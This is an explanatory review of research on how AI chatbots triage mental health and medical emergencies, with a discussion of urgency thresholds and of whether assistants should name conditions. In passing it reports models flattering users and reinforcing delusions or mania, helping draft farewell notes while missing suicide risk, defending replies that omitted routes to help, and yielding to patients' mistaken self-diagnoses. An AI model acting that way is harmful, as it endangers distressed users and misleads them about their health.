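The 15 chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9%. In all 23 cases, the chatbot recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Two models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick, made 14 of these errors, and seven chatbots made none.

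Most of the missed emergencies were not about suicide. Seven chatbots under-triaged a person whose panic disorder was so severe that they had barely eaten for five days and couldn't stay safe alone. Five under-triaged a delirious dementia patient who was refusing food, fluids and essential medicine. The chatbots often described how badly the person was doing, but gave the absence of a suicide plan or violence as a reason to wait a day or two. None of the Columbia screener's six questions would pick up someone who can no longer eat or recognise danger, so a general-purpose assistant that triaged people with suicide questions alone would miss them too.

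For the less urgent cases, every error overstated the urgency. Of the 786 wrong answers across all levels, 763 recommended more urgent care than the vignette called for. Random guessing would get a quarter of the intermediate cases right, but nine chatbots did worse, and four got none right. Nearly 95% of the errors were off by only one level, so the typical mistake was telling someone who should be seen this week to be seen within two days.

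Some of these errors may come from the answer key. When 50 clinicians rated the vignettes, pairs judging the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time, and they disagreed most about the middle levels. The clinicians clearly agreed on 11 of the intermediate vignettes, but rated five of those one level above the answer key. When Weilnhammer and colleagues used the clinicians' ratings as the standard, the chatbots still did worst on intermediate cases, and the rate of missed emergencies rose to 8.1%. These ratings weren't an ideal standard either, because the researchers knew the specialty of only 12 clinicians, and only one of those was a psychiatrist.

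Defining the four levels for the chatbots did not seem to help. In a second test, the researchers left out the definitions and asked for one sentence of advice, which another model then sorted into the same levels. Accuracy was 58.9%, compared with 53.2% in the main test, and the chatbots again caught most emergencies and over-triaged many other cases. The extra sorting step means the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the result gives reason to doubt that listing triage levels in an assistant's instructions is enough. A real triage protocol also contains questions and rules for getting from the answers to a level, which this experiment did not test.

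The messages were also unusually informative. Their median length was 564 words, while a message like "I'm so tired. I don't think I can keep doing this" has 11. The chatbots therefore had an easier task than they would with many real users, who may leave out the most important fact.

### Good ordering, badly placed thresholds

A chatbot could recognise every emergency but rate all other cases one level too high, calling routine cases intermediate, intermediate cases urgent and urgent cases emergencies. On a test with equal numbers of cases at each of these four levels, it would be right only 25% of the time, but it would never rank a milder case above a more serious one. If its developer converted its "urgent" answers to intermediate and its "intermediate" answers to routine, its accuracy would rise to 75% and it would still catch every emergency.

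Weilnhammer and colleagues think many of the errors in their test came from where each chatbot set the cut-offs between urgency levels. They compared each chatbot's ranking of the cases with the intended one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. All 15 chatbots scored between 0.79 and 0.87. Their accuracy varied much more, from 42% for GPT-4o to 72% for Grok-4, and had little to do with how well they ranked the cases. A statistical model that gave each chatbot its own cut-offs also fitted the answers much better than one with shared cut-offs. Letting the chatbots differ in how sharply they distinguished the levels improved the fit very little.

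The researchers then worked out a correction for each chatbot, like the one in the imaginary example, and applied it to new messages about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and none of the 13 chatbots that were still available caught fewer emergencies. This is good evidence that thresholds matter, but the corrections might work less well on new cases.

If the explanation is right, a developer could make an assistant's advice much better without teaching it more psychiatry. Newer models won't necessarily fix the problem by themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 25 percentage points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5.4 was slightly less accurate than GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less accurate than Sonnet 4.

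### The missed emergencies of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT for health questions. It is a borderline case of a general-purpose assistant, since OpenAI built it for health but says it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it through the ordinary website within days of the launch, and report the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

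The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with measurements such as blood tests. For each of these 60 vignettes, they varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether something like a lack of insurance stood in the way of care. This gave 16 variants of each vignette, or 960 responses in total. Half the vignettes had one correct level of urgency, and the other half had two acceptable levels.

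Among cases with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health did best on those of intermediate urgency. It was right for 93% of the cases that needed a doctor within weeks and 77% of those that needed one within 24 to 48 hours. It was right for only 35% of the cases that people could safely watch at home, and it under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies. The chatbots in Weilnhammer's study did worst on cases of intermediate urgency and best on emergencies.

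The emergencies in this group were a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. As with the person who had stopped eating, the chatbot had most of the right facts, but its threshold for an emergency was too high. When Ramaswamy and colleagues later added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health recommended going to an emergency department in all 128 responses.

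None of the emergencies was psychiatric, so we can infer very little about mental health from the 51.6%. In the psychiatric cases with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in one of 64 responses and over-triaged in 11, which is closer to what Weilnhammer found.

Researchers tested whether ChatGPT displayed its crisis banner, a "Help is available" message with a link to 988, in seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses (18%). In one scenario where the patient had thought of a specific method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history. It appeared in none of the 16 responses when the researchers added normal test results, although the patient was in just as much danger.

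The alerts are better described as erratic than as "inverted relative to clinical risk", the phrase Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior researchers, used in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). They appeared in 17% of responses where the patient had active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, 24% where the patient had active thoughts but no method, and 6% where the patient only wished not to wake up. Most of the alerts came from two scenarios, and the researchers told the journal's reviewers that they found no systematic relationship between the alerts and clinical severity. Erratic alerts are still a problem because users can't learn when to rely on them.

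### How much the answer format matters

According to Pulse Today, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The prompts were unusual in that they required ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message, to answer with a single letter from A to D, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these instructions affected the result. They first pointed out that the 64 emergency responses behind the headline figure came from only four vignettes, each in 16 variants, and that 28 of the 33 misses were in the two asthma vignettes. One of the journal's reviewers had similarly objected before publication that variants which barely change the answer add little to a test.

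In their first study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own version of the asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each of two formats, one requiring a letter as the answer and one allowing models to answer in their own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in the letter format but recommended emergency care every time in its own words. GPT-5.2 was right four times with letters and 25 times in its own words, and Gemini 3 Flash was right six times and 25 times. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

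This apparently strong defence of chatbots did not hold up in the second study. The researchers ran the 60 original vignettes through six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer separately and kept the medical facts the same. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also acted as judges, each converting the free-text answers into letters.

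| Wording and form of answer | Acceptable answers, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's own style, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's own style, letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The chatbots had the worst result in the table when they and the patients both wrote naturally, and they missed emergencies at almost the original rate of 51.6%. Free text had helped three models on one case but did not help them in general. Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept this and had to drop the argument they made in an earlier version of their paper.

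They also read the advice in the third row's answers. Every answer scored as a miss had received a C, for care within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers recommended same-day care, or going straight to an emergency department if, for example, the patient had a high blood sugar reading or no way to take one. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of free-text answers included conditional advice like this, and 37% included at least one question for the patient.

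This is very close to the conditional advice that suits a nonclinical assistant, but a scoring system with four letters can't give credit for it. The scoring is still partly fair, because a frightened person with no glucose meter may also stop reading at "be seen today." Researchers would have to let the patient reply, or watch what they do, to find out whether the conditions work.

Format also can't explain all the errors in the original test. Given the original prompt, all six models in the second study sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency department every time. ChatGPT Health had answered the same prompt with a C. It gave that answer in 13 of the 16 variants of the vignette, so it probably had a weakness that the other models lacked. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region.

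The two teams also disagree about the medicine. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer for the asthma patients. Ramaswamy's team had based its answers on professional guidelines, and three physicians had assessed each case independently. The team also argues that tidy vignettes show chatbots at their best, so errors would probably be more common with real patients. Healthcare Brew mentions an earlier British study, with a different design, in which ordinary chatbots triaged users wrongly most of the time.

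One small experiment by Fraile Navarro's team supports the case for a triage protocol. The team added instructions to reason like a front-line clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone needed to examine the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant then gave acceptable answers in 90% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 88%, better than either had done in the four main formats. The researchers ran this version only once, and just three of the 30 pairs of vignettes concerned mental health. Still, guidance on how to reason about urgency may help more than only defining the levels, as Weilnhammer's team did.

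### Choosing a threshold

An accuracy score gives every mistake equal weight, but clinicians consider some mistakes worse than others. Decision theory has a simple rule for weighing false alarms against misses.

Let *p* be the probability that a user is in an emergency, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the assistant recommends emergency care, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × F. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × M. Recommending emergency care is the better choice when:

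*p* × M > (1 − *p*) × F

which rearranges to:

*p* > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should recommend emergency care whenever the chance that the person needs it is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. It should therefore recommend emergency care even when it is 97% sure that the person doesn't need it.

| How bad a miss is, compared with a false alarm | Recommend emergency care above |
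|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 5 times as bad | 17% |
| 20 times as bad | 4.8% |
| 50 times as bad | 2.0% |
| 1,000 times as bad | 0.1% |

Suppose 1,000 people send messages that each suggest a 3% chance of an emergency, and 30 of them are having one. Let F be the harm from an unnecessary hospital trip and 50F the harm from a missed emergency. If the assistant sends everyone to hospital, it causes 970 unnecessary trips, for a total harm of 970F. If it sends no one, it misses 30 emergencies, for a total harm of 1,500F. Over-triage is therefore the better policy here.

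Suppose that a false alarm is more harmful than the developer first thought, because some of those 970 people will meet the police or never mention suicide to anyone again. If a miss is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, 30 misses do as much harm as 600 false alarms (600F). The same policy then does more harm than good, even though the users and the model's judgement haven't changed. A developer that over-triages has therefore chosen how to weigh these harms, even if nobody at the company wrote the numbers down.

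The rule also suggests that an assistant needs several thresholds, because a false alarm does more harm when the response is more intrusive. The threshold can be very low for showing a helpline number, but it needs to be higher for alerting a relative and much higher for sending the police.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots which missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more. GPT-5.4 missed no emergencies, but it sent 21 of the 28 urgent cases to emergency care. Grok-4 missed one of the 26 emergencies it answered and sent seven of the urgent cases to emergency care. Compared with Grok-4, GPT-5.4 produced 14 more false alarms and avoided about one miss, which is worthwhile if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

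But a quarter of the test cases were emergencies, which are much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose 1,000 users have urgent problems and 100 have emergencies. At the same rates, GPT-5.4 would raise 750 false alarms and miss nobody, while Grok-4 would raise 250 and miss about four people. GPT-5.4 would then raise around 130 extra false alarms for each miss it avoided, so if one miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, Grok-4 would have the better thresholds. Grok-4's miss rate is based on a single missed case, which is far too few for a reliable estimate, and sending someone to hospital a day early is among the milder false alarms. Still, the example shows why a developer can't copy a threshold from a benchmark into a product.

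Applying the rule requires a probability, and chatbots don't supply a useful one. In Weilnhammer's test, the chatbots described their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's stated confidence did not predict whether it was right. A developer would have to estimate the probabilities from past cases with known outcomes, but general-purpose assistants rarely have these because users seldom report what happened.

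The rule also assumes that people follow the advice. If half of those in an emergency ignore it, and half of the others do too, the harm it prevents and the harm it causes both halve, so the threshold stays the same. But the two groups may respond differently. Someone determined to die may ignore advice that an anxious, healthy person follows at once. In that case the advice mostly produces false alarms, and the developer would do better to make it more persuasive than to give it more often.

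### The uncertain middle

A threshold matters most at the middle levels of urgency, where the tests give the least guidance. Weilnhammer and colleagues see a similar pattern in a study by the research organisation RAND, which used 30 questions related to suicide. Chatbots' willingness to answer matched clinicians' ratings of risk at the two extremes but not in between. Willingness to answer isn't a triage decision, but the pattern suggests that chatbots have learned to handle obvious cases and respond less predictably to the rest.

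Pressure from other people can also change how an assistant judges a borderline case. When a friend or relative in Ramaswamy's vignettes played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health changed its answer in 13.3% of the cases with two acceptable urgency levels, compared with 3.3% without such a remark. These remarks had no significant effect in cases with one correct answer. People in distress often play down their own symptoms, as the writer in the Columbia example did by saying they had only been dramatic.

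Race, gender and obstacles to care made no significant difference in Ramaswamy's test. But the test produced too few errors to rule out a bias, and the researchers say their results are compatible with a clinically important disadvantage for Black patients.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

A conversation gives an assistant more information than a single message, and more chances to make mistakes. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The researchers work for Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers and released the benchmark in October. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. With some help from a model, they also listed what a good reply to each conversation should do. Three models then checked the replies against these lists, and one of the three, Llama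 4 Maverick, was also among the 25 tested.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. Replies that the clinicians had written or revised met 98.7%, though only the clinicians could see the criteria. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese developers. Almost all of them avoided harmful content and moralising, but the median model met only 46% of the criteria for calming a dangerous situation.

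The models were better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, its final reply left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted it to take to connect the user with help. The missing step might be naming a particular crisis service, so a reply could leave it out and still refer the user to help. The researchers read 200 of the conversations with a missing step and found that the model offered no route to human help in 5.5% of them. On those figures, the models offered no human help in about 2% of all the conversations where they recognised the crisis.

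The scoring rule accounts for part of the gap. The judges marked only the last reply, and in about a fifth of the incomplete longer conversations, the model had suggested help earlier but not in that reply. This may be acceptable if the user already has the number, but it may also be the same behaviour that Nepal and colleagues saw in chatbots that stopped recommending help after a refusal.

More troubling for triage, the models barely improved as the danger grew, meeting about 70% of the criteria when users were planning to harm themselves and 72% when users were already doing so. A clinician would hope for a much stronger response to the second group. One model's content filter was also poorly targeted, returning an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

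Rein and colleagues also tested whether the models were unable to write better replies or preferred their own. They showed models a failed reply beside one that met the missing criterion and asked which was the better message to send. In about 85% of the failures, weighted by importance, the model did not choose the reply that met the criterion but could identify it when told what the criterion was. When a reply had left out a step towards getting help, the model's explanation defended the omission 39% of the time.

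As in Weilnhammer's finding about thresholds, the models could often detect the difference that mattered to clinicians, but their replies reflected a different standard. The clinicians' standard may not always be right. Longer replies met more criteria, and the leading model fell to seventh place after an adjustment for length. Its median reply was 747 words, which may be more than a user wants at two in the morning. The researchers also found only weak evidence that a model's score matched clinicians' overall opinion of its replies.

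Most of the longer conversations had only three user messages, which the clinicians had written in advance, so the user couldn't respond to what the model said. In a separate set of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, testers tried to provoke bad replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. Eighteen of the 20 contained at least one serious fault, most often flattering agreement. Because these were hostile tests of one model, they can't show how often ordinary long conversations contain serious faults.

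Users also bring assistants crises other than suicide and self-harm. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2025) sorted more than 2,000 messages from 12 public datasets into six kinds of mental health crisis and rated models' replies on a five-point scale, from harmful to fully appropriate. The first version tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and Llama 4 Scout, and the researchers later extended the audit to five models. They concluded that developers needed to improve crisis detection, and that a model's safety training mattered more than its size or whether its weights were public. Two of the three original models are small, cheap versions of larger ones, so the results are a poor guide to what the best assistants do now.

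### What newer models do

Transluce published the broadest test of recent models at the end of August 2026. It covered 77 model versions released up to July 2026, in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Transluce found almost no cases of the newer models encouraging or assisting suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than their predecessors had. The newer models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

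Transluce, which had special access, also found that the consumer apps were not generally safer than the same models behind a developer interface, apart from the apps' crisis banners. If so, tests like Weilnhammer's probably give a fair picture of what the models would say in the apps, but they leave out the banners, which Ramaswamy's team found to be erratic in ChatGPT Health.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes the company Mpathic's tests of six models, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each lasting 10 to 15 turns. The models generally handled explicit risk better than less obvious distress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. All the models did less well on eating disorders, where users often presented the signs as dieting, discipline or fitness.

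Transluce noticed that recent models still sometimes missed signs of suicide risk when users asked for help with a task. They would help write a farewell note, or a story about suicide whose details suggested that it was about the user. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task". In the Columbia example, the clearest sign of an emergency was the writer's letter to their sister, which the assistant knew about only because the writer mentioned it. If the writer had instead asked for help with the letter's wording in a new chat, a current assistant might have treated the request as ordinary editing.

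## Whether an assistant should infer or name a specific condition

A farewell letter signals danger whatever condition its writer has, if any. Other messages describe a pattern that psychiatrists have a name for. For example, a user might ask for help with a launch email for a new business and mention that they have slept three hours a night for four nights, feel invincible, and have put $14,000 of stock on credit cards.

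This could be **mania**, a period of abnormally high mood and energy in which people need little sleep and often take risks they would normally avoid. Mania is the defining feature of one form of bipolar disorder, and most people with that form also have periods of depression. But a stimulant drug, steroid tablets or an overactive thyroid can cause much the same symptoms, and some people are simply excited about a business and can afford the stock.

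### Four things the assistant could do

| Act | What it might look like here |
|---|---|
| Noticing symptoms | "Three hours a night is very little. Do you feel tired at all?" |
| Adjusting replies on a private inference | The assistant suspects mania, doesn't mention it, and suggests sleeping before sending the email or buying anything else |
| Raising a possibility | "Several things can cause this, including some medicines, a thyroid problem and a manic episode. A doctor can find out which." |
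| Telling the user they have it | "You are having a manic episode." |

Noticing is the safest of the four because the user can correct it. Someone with a new baby will say so and probably add that they are exhausted. Someone in a manic episode often isn't tired, so the answer helps distinguish the two. The danger is that the user replies "never felt better" and the assistant goes back to the email without recognizing that the reply may be a sign of mania.

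An assistant can protect a user's money and health by adjusting its responses, without arguing about whether the user is ill. In August 2025 OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and believes they are invincible and can drive around the clock. It admitted that ChatGPT might mistake this for play and reinforce it by exploring the idea with curiosity. It planned to have the model explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest before any action. That advice is sound whether the cause is mania or a thyroid problem. But an assistant that acts on an unstated suspicion may also become less helpful to a healthy person, who can't dispute a reason they don't know about.

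Naming a possible condition gives the user a term to look up and take to a doctor, though a frightened user may remember only the worst possibility mentioned. Telling the user that they have the condition claims a certainty the assistant doesn't have. It also seems to gain little, since a user who would act on "you are manic" would probably also act on "this could be mania, and a doctor should see you today".

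OpenAI and Anthropic both rule out diagnosis by their assistants, so an assistant clearly may not tell users they have a specific condition. It is less clear whether an assistant may mention a condition as a possibility, and most of the disagreement is about that.

### The case against naming

A doctor who saw this user could test their blood and urine and ask their partner whether this had happened before. Even with such help, doctors often misdiagnose bipolar disorder. *Correlates of long duration of untreated illness (DUI)* explains that depression often appears before any mania, that mania with psychotic features can be mistaken for a psychotic disorder, and that milder forms can look like a personality disorder.

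The user may also have a theory about their condition, and the assistant may adopt it. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested models on medical cases in which simulated patients insisted on mistaken beliefs about their illness. The models sometimes accepted even a made-up condition, and changed their diagnosis when the patient blamed an unrelated organ. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so assistants in ordinary use may resist better. But if our user insists that this is just ADHD "finally working for me", an agreeable assistant could make that guess look like a second opinion. *What's the Difference?* (2026) points out that lay people have few independent ways to check such an opinion.

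People can also adopt a diagnostic label that doesn't fit them. In *Inform and do no harm*, Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 215 healthy young adults to a workshop about ADHD, the same workshop with a short lesson on how expectations affect symptoms, or a workshop about sleep. The researchers had excluded anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis or a high score on an ADHD screener. They then asked how strongly participants agreed with the statement "I believe I have ADHD".

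| Workshop | Rated 3 to 5 out of 5 before | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD with the extra lesson | 26% | 41% | 35% |
| Sleep | 29% | 27% | 30% |

A rating of 3 is the midpoint of the scale, so some of these people had become unsure rather than convinced. Their reported symptoms did not increase. But the workshop lasted only half an hour, and nobody in it was told that they personally seemed to have ADHD. A chatbot that discusses someone's own habits with them might have a larger effect.

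Other people fear being told they may have a specific condition. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), web searches can highlight severe or unlikely conditions and worsen health anxiety. A chatbot fits its explanation to the details a user provides, which could calm the user by putting a symptom in context or make an unlikely condition seem to apply to them.

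Labels affect how other people see a person, but experiments have found only small effects. In *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health* (2024), adding a label to a description led readers to judge the person as having slightly less control over their problems and being slightly more suitable for professional treatment, but did not increase readers' empathy. A randomised trial, *Impact of alternative terminology for depression on help‐seeking intention* (2022), found that the word "depression" made a condition seem more serious but made no other difference. Judging a stranger in a description is very different from living with the label. Vitiello, Mykletun and colleagues (2026), in *Psychiatric diagnosis on the edge*, warn that a diagnosis can expose patients to stigma, leave them feeling hopeless or put them off care.

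The most serious worry is that a wrong label delays the right treatment. *Duration of untreated bipolar disorder* (Zhang, 2017) compared 161 patients whose bipolar disorder had gone untreated for more than two years with 359 who had received treatment sooner. Doctors had previously misdiagnosed 65% of the first group and 46% of the second with major depression, and 31% and 11% with schizophrenia. These figures don't prove that the misdiagnoses caused the delays, because people who go longer without the right treatment have more time to be misdiagnosed.

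There is no comparable evidence for chatbots. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes a test in which an older version of ChatGPT answered incomplete self-diagnosis questions, and evaluators judged only 31% of its 94 answers correct. The test did not measure whether the answers delayed anyone's treatment. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026) found that studies of how people respond to chatbots' medical advice mostly measured their intentions rather than their actions.

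### The case for naming

Delays in diagnosing bipolar disorder also support the other side. *Evidence of factors influencing delays in the diagnosis and treatment* (2023) describes an American survey from 2000 in which about a third of people with the disorder waited more than ten years after their first symptoms before seeking help. Doctors initially misdiagnosed 69% of the respondents, and those patients consulted four physicians before getting the right diagnosis. Lublóy, Keresztúri and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring factors of diagnostic delay for patients with bipolar disorder*, write that the delay in diagnosis can be as long as 10 to 15 years.

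One likely reason is that people see a doctor when they are depressed and don't mention the two weeks when they felt wonderful, because that didn't seem like an illness. An assistant may be the only one they tell about those two weeks as they happen. If it recommends only rest, the user may sleep, recover, and tell the next doctor only about the depression. If it also says the episode could be mania, the user will at least know that it is worth reporting.

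Naming a condition may also prompt people to seek care. In the Australian survey *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey* (2025), nearly half of respondents applied a depression label to a fictional person whose symptoms fell short of the disorder. Respondents who used such labels for mild cases or well people reported a stronger intention to see a health professional or take medication, and were no less willing to try self-help. This could lead someone with passing sadness to take medication they don't need, but for our user, a visit to the doctor is the outcome the assistant should aim for. The survey shows only an association, and people who favour treatment may use diagnostic words more freely.

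Vitiello and colleagues report that a formal diagnosis can bring relief, hope and a sense of control, particularly when patients feel well informed about it. A chatbot's suggestion can be a first step towards a formal diagnosis. *Increasing self- and desired psychiatric diagnoses among emerging adults* (2025) notes that some people who recognise themselves in online material about a disorder then ask a professional whether they have it.

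Finally, refusing to name an obvious possibility can be evasive. If a user asks, "Could this be mania?" and the assistant replies only that it can't diagnose, it withholds information the user could find in any public library. An assistant can also mislead by mentioning a mild cause and omitting the serious ones, as in OpenAI's model reply about the thought-stealing aircraft. If an assistant suggests any cause, it should include the ones that most need a doctor's attention.

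The extra ten-minute lesson in the ADHD trial explained how people who expect a disorder can reinterpret normal experiences as signs of it. An assistant discussing poor concentration could do less harm by similarly explaining how common it is and what else causes it. The same reassurance would be dangerous for our user, since going four nights on three hours' sleep without tiredness is not a normal variation. How much an assistant normalises a symptom therefore has to depend on how urgent the situation would be if the worrying explanation were true.

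### How well models diagnose from text

The strongest recent models can match many clinicians on psychiatric material that someone else has prepared. In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) gave four models from OpenAI and Google 106 teaching cases from a companion to the American diagnostic manual. The best result came from OpenAI's o3-pro with a second step, in which it checked whether the patient needed both diagnoses in each pair it had proposed. It found 78% of the correct diagnoses, and 78% of the diagnoses it gave were correct. Without that step, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 257 diagnoses, of which 133 were wrong.

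One of the 106 people had no disorder, and every model diagnosed one anyway. The prompt had encouraged this mistake by stating that the patient had "one or more" diagnoses. The failure is still worrying for a general-purpose assistant, because most of its users don't have the condition in question. As with suicide detection, even a modest false-alarm rate would then produce more false alarms than correct suggestions.

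Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, studied how well models and clinicians identify symptoms, the step before diagnosis. An actor played patients with mania, depression and schizophrenia in three interviews. Ten models read the transcripts, and 108 clinicians, mostly early in their careers, watched the videos. All of them judged whether each of 100 symptoms was present, absent or impossible to assess. The researchers then compared their answers with those of an expert panel.

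GPT-5.1 agreed with the panel on 72% of items, while the average clinician agreed with it on 68%. On the mania interview the figures were 76% and 68%, though none of the differences for individual interviews was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Nine of the 100 items, such as restless movement, depend on watching the patient. GPT-5.1 marked these as impossible to assess 63% of the time. That is sensible when working from a transcript, but it leaves out some of the evidence a clinician would use. GPT-5.1 had a full psychiatric interview to work from, whereas our user has supplied three facts and a request for an email.

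Models perform less consistently on people's own accounts of themselves. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) tested models on screening patients' narratives for several disorders, and accuracy ranged from 49% to 86% depending on the model and the task. Models tended to discount symptoms when the narrative also mentioned something protective. A model might therefore underestimate how unwell a manic user is if the user adds that their family supports their new business.

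In *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 15 of 21 judgements right based on first-person accounts of personality disorders, better than the average professional. But the models diagnosed borderline personality disorder too often and narcissistic personality disorder almost never, so a model that does well on average may still be biased toward one diagnosis.

Most of this research uses existing records or invented cases. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (2026) reviewed 29 studies of screening and diagnosis, and only two collected new data from people.

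### What happens when people use the models

A randomised study of physical illness shows the largest gap between a model's knowledge and its users' decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 British adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including gallstones, pneumonia, a common cold and a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

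Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Participants then chose a disposition and named the conditions behind their choice. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

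| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right disposition | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

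People using a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and both groups tended to underestimate the urgency. The control group was better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of identifying a relevant one.

Participants did not always give the model all the relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete account. Participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with gallstones left out where the pain was and how bad it was. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

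More was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and left participants to choose among them. The participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions. The models had often suggested the right condition, but participants couldn't tell it from the wrong ones. This is a problem for an assistant that lists several possibilities, hoping the user will pick the right one.

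The study's participants acted out scenarios, so they may have forgotten details that they would notice in their own bodies. None of the ten scenarios was psychiatric. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are old. The researchers expect newer models to know more medicine but consider it unclear whether that will help real users. Simulated patients got better results than the human participants, and their results predicted the human results poorly.

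In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, draws on this and the ChatGPT Health study to advise patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now. That advice has a drawback he doesn't discuss, since people in Bean's study who used search engines and websites instead also chose the wrong disposition most of the time.

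### A newer study with real symptoms

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot does better when it asks questions before answering. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a research chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead, as an ordinary assistant does. Two worked through the standard questions doctors use to take a medical history, and two chose their own questions.

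The researchers counted a result as accurate if the chatbot's five suggestions included the diagnosis the participant later reported receiving from a health professional. The four versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the chatbot's own questions, a difference that was not significant. These results support the use of questions, as protocols require, but give little reason to think the questions must be fixed in advance.

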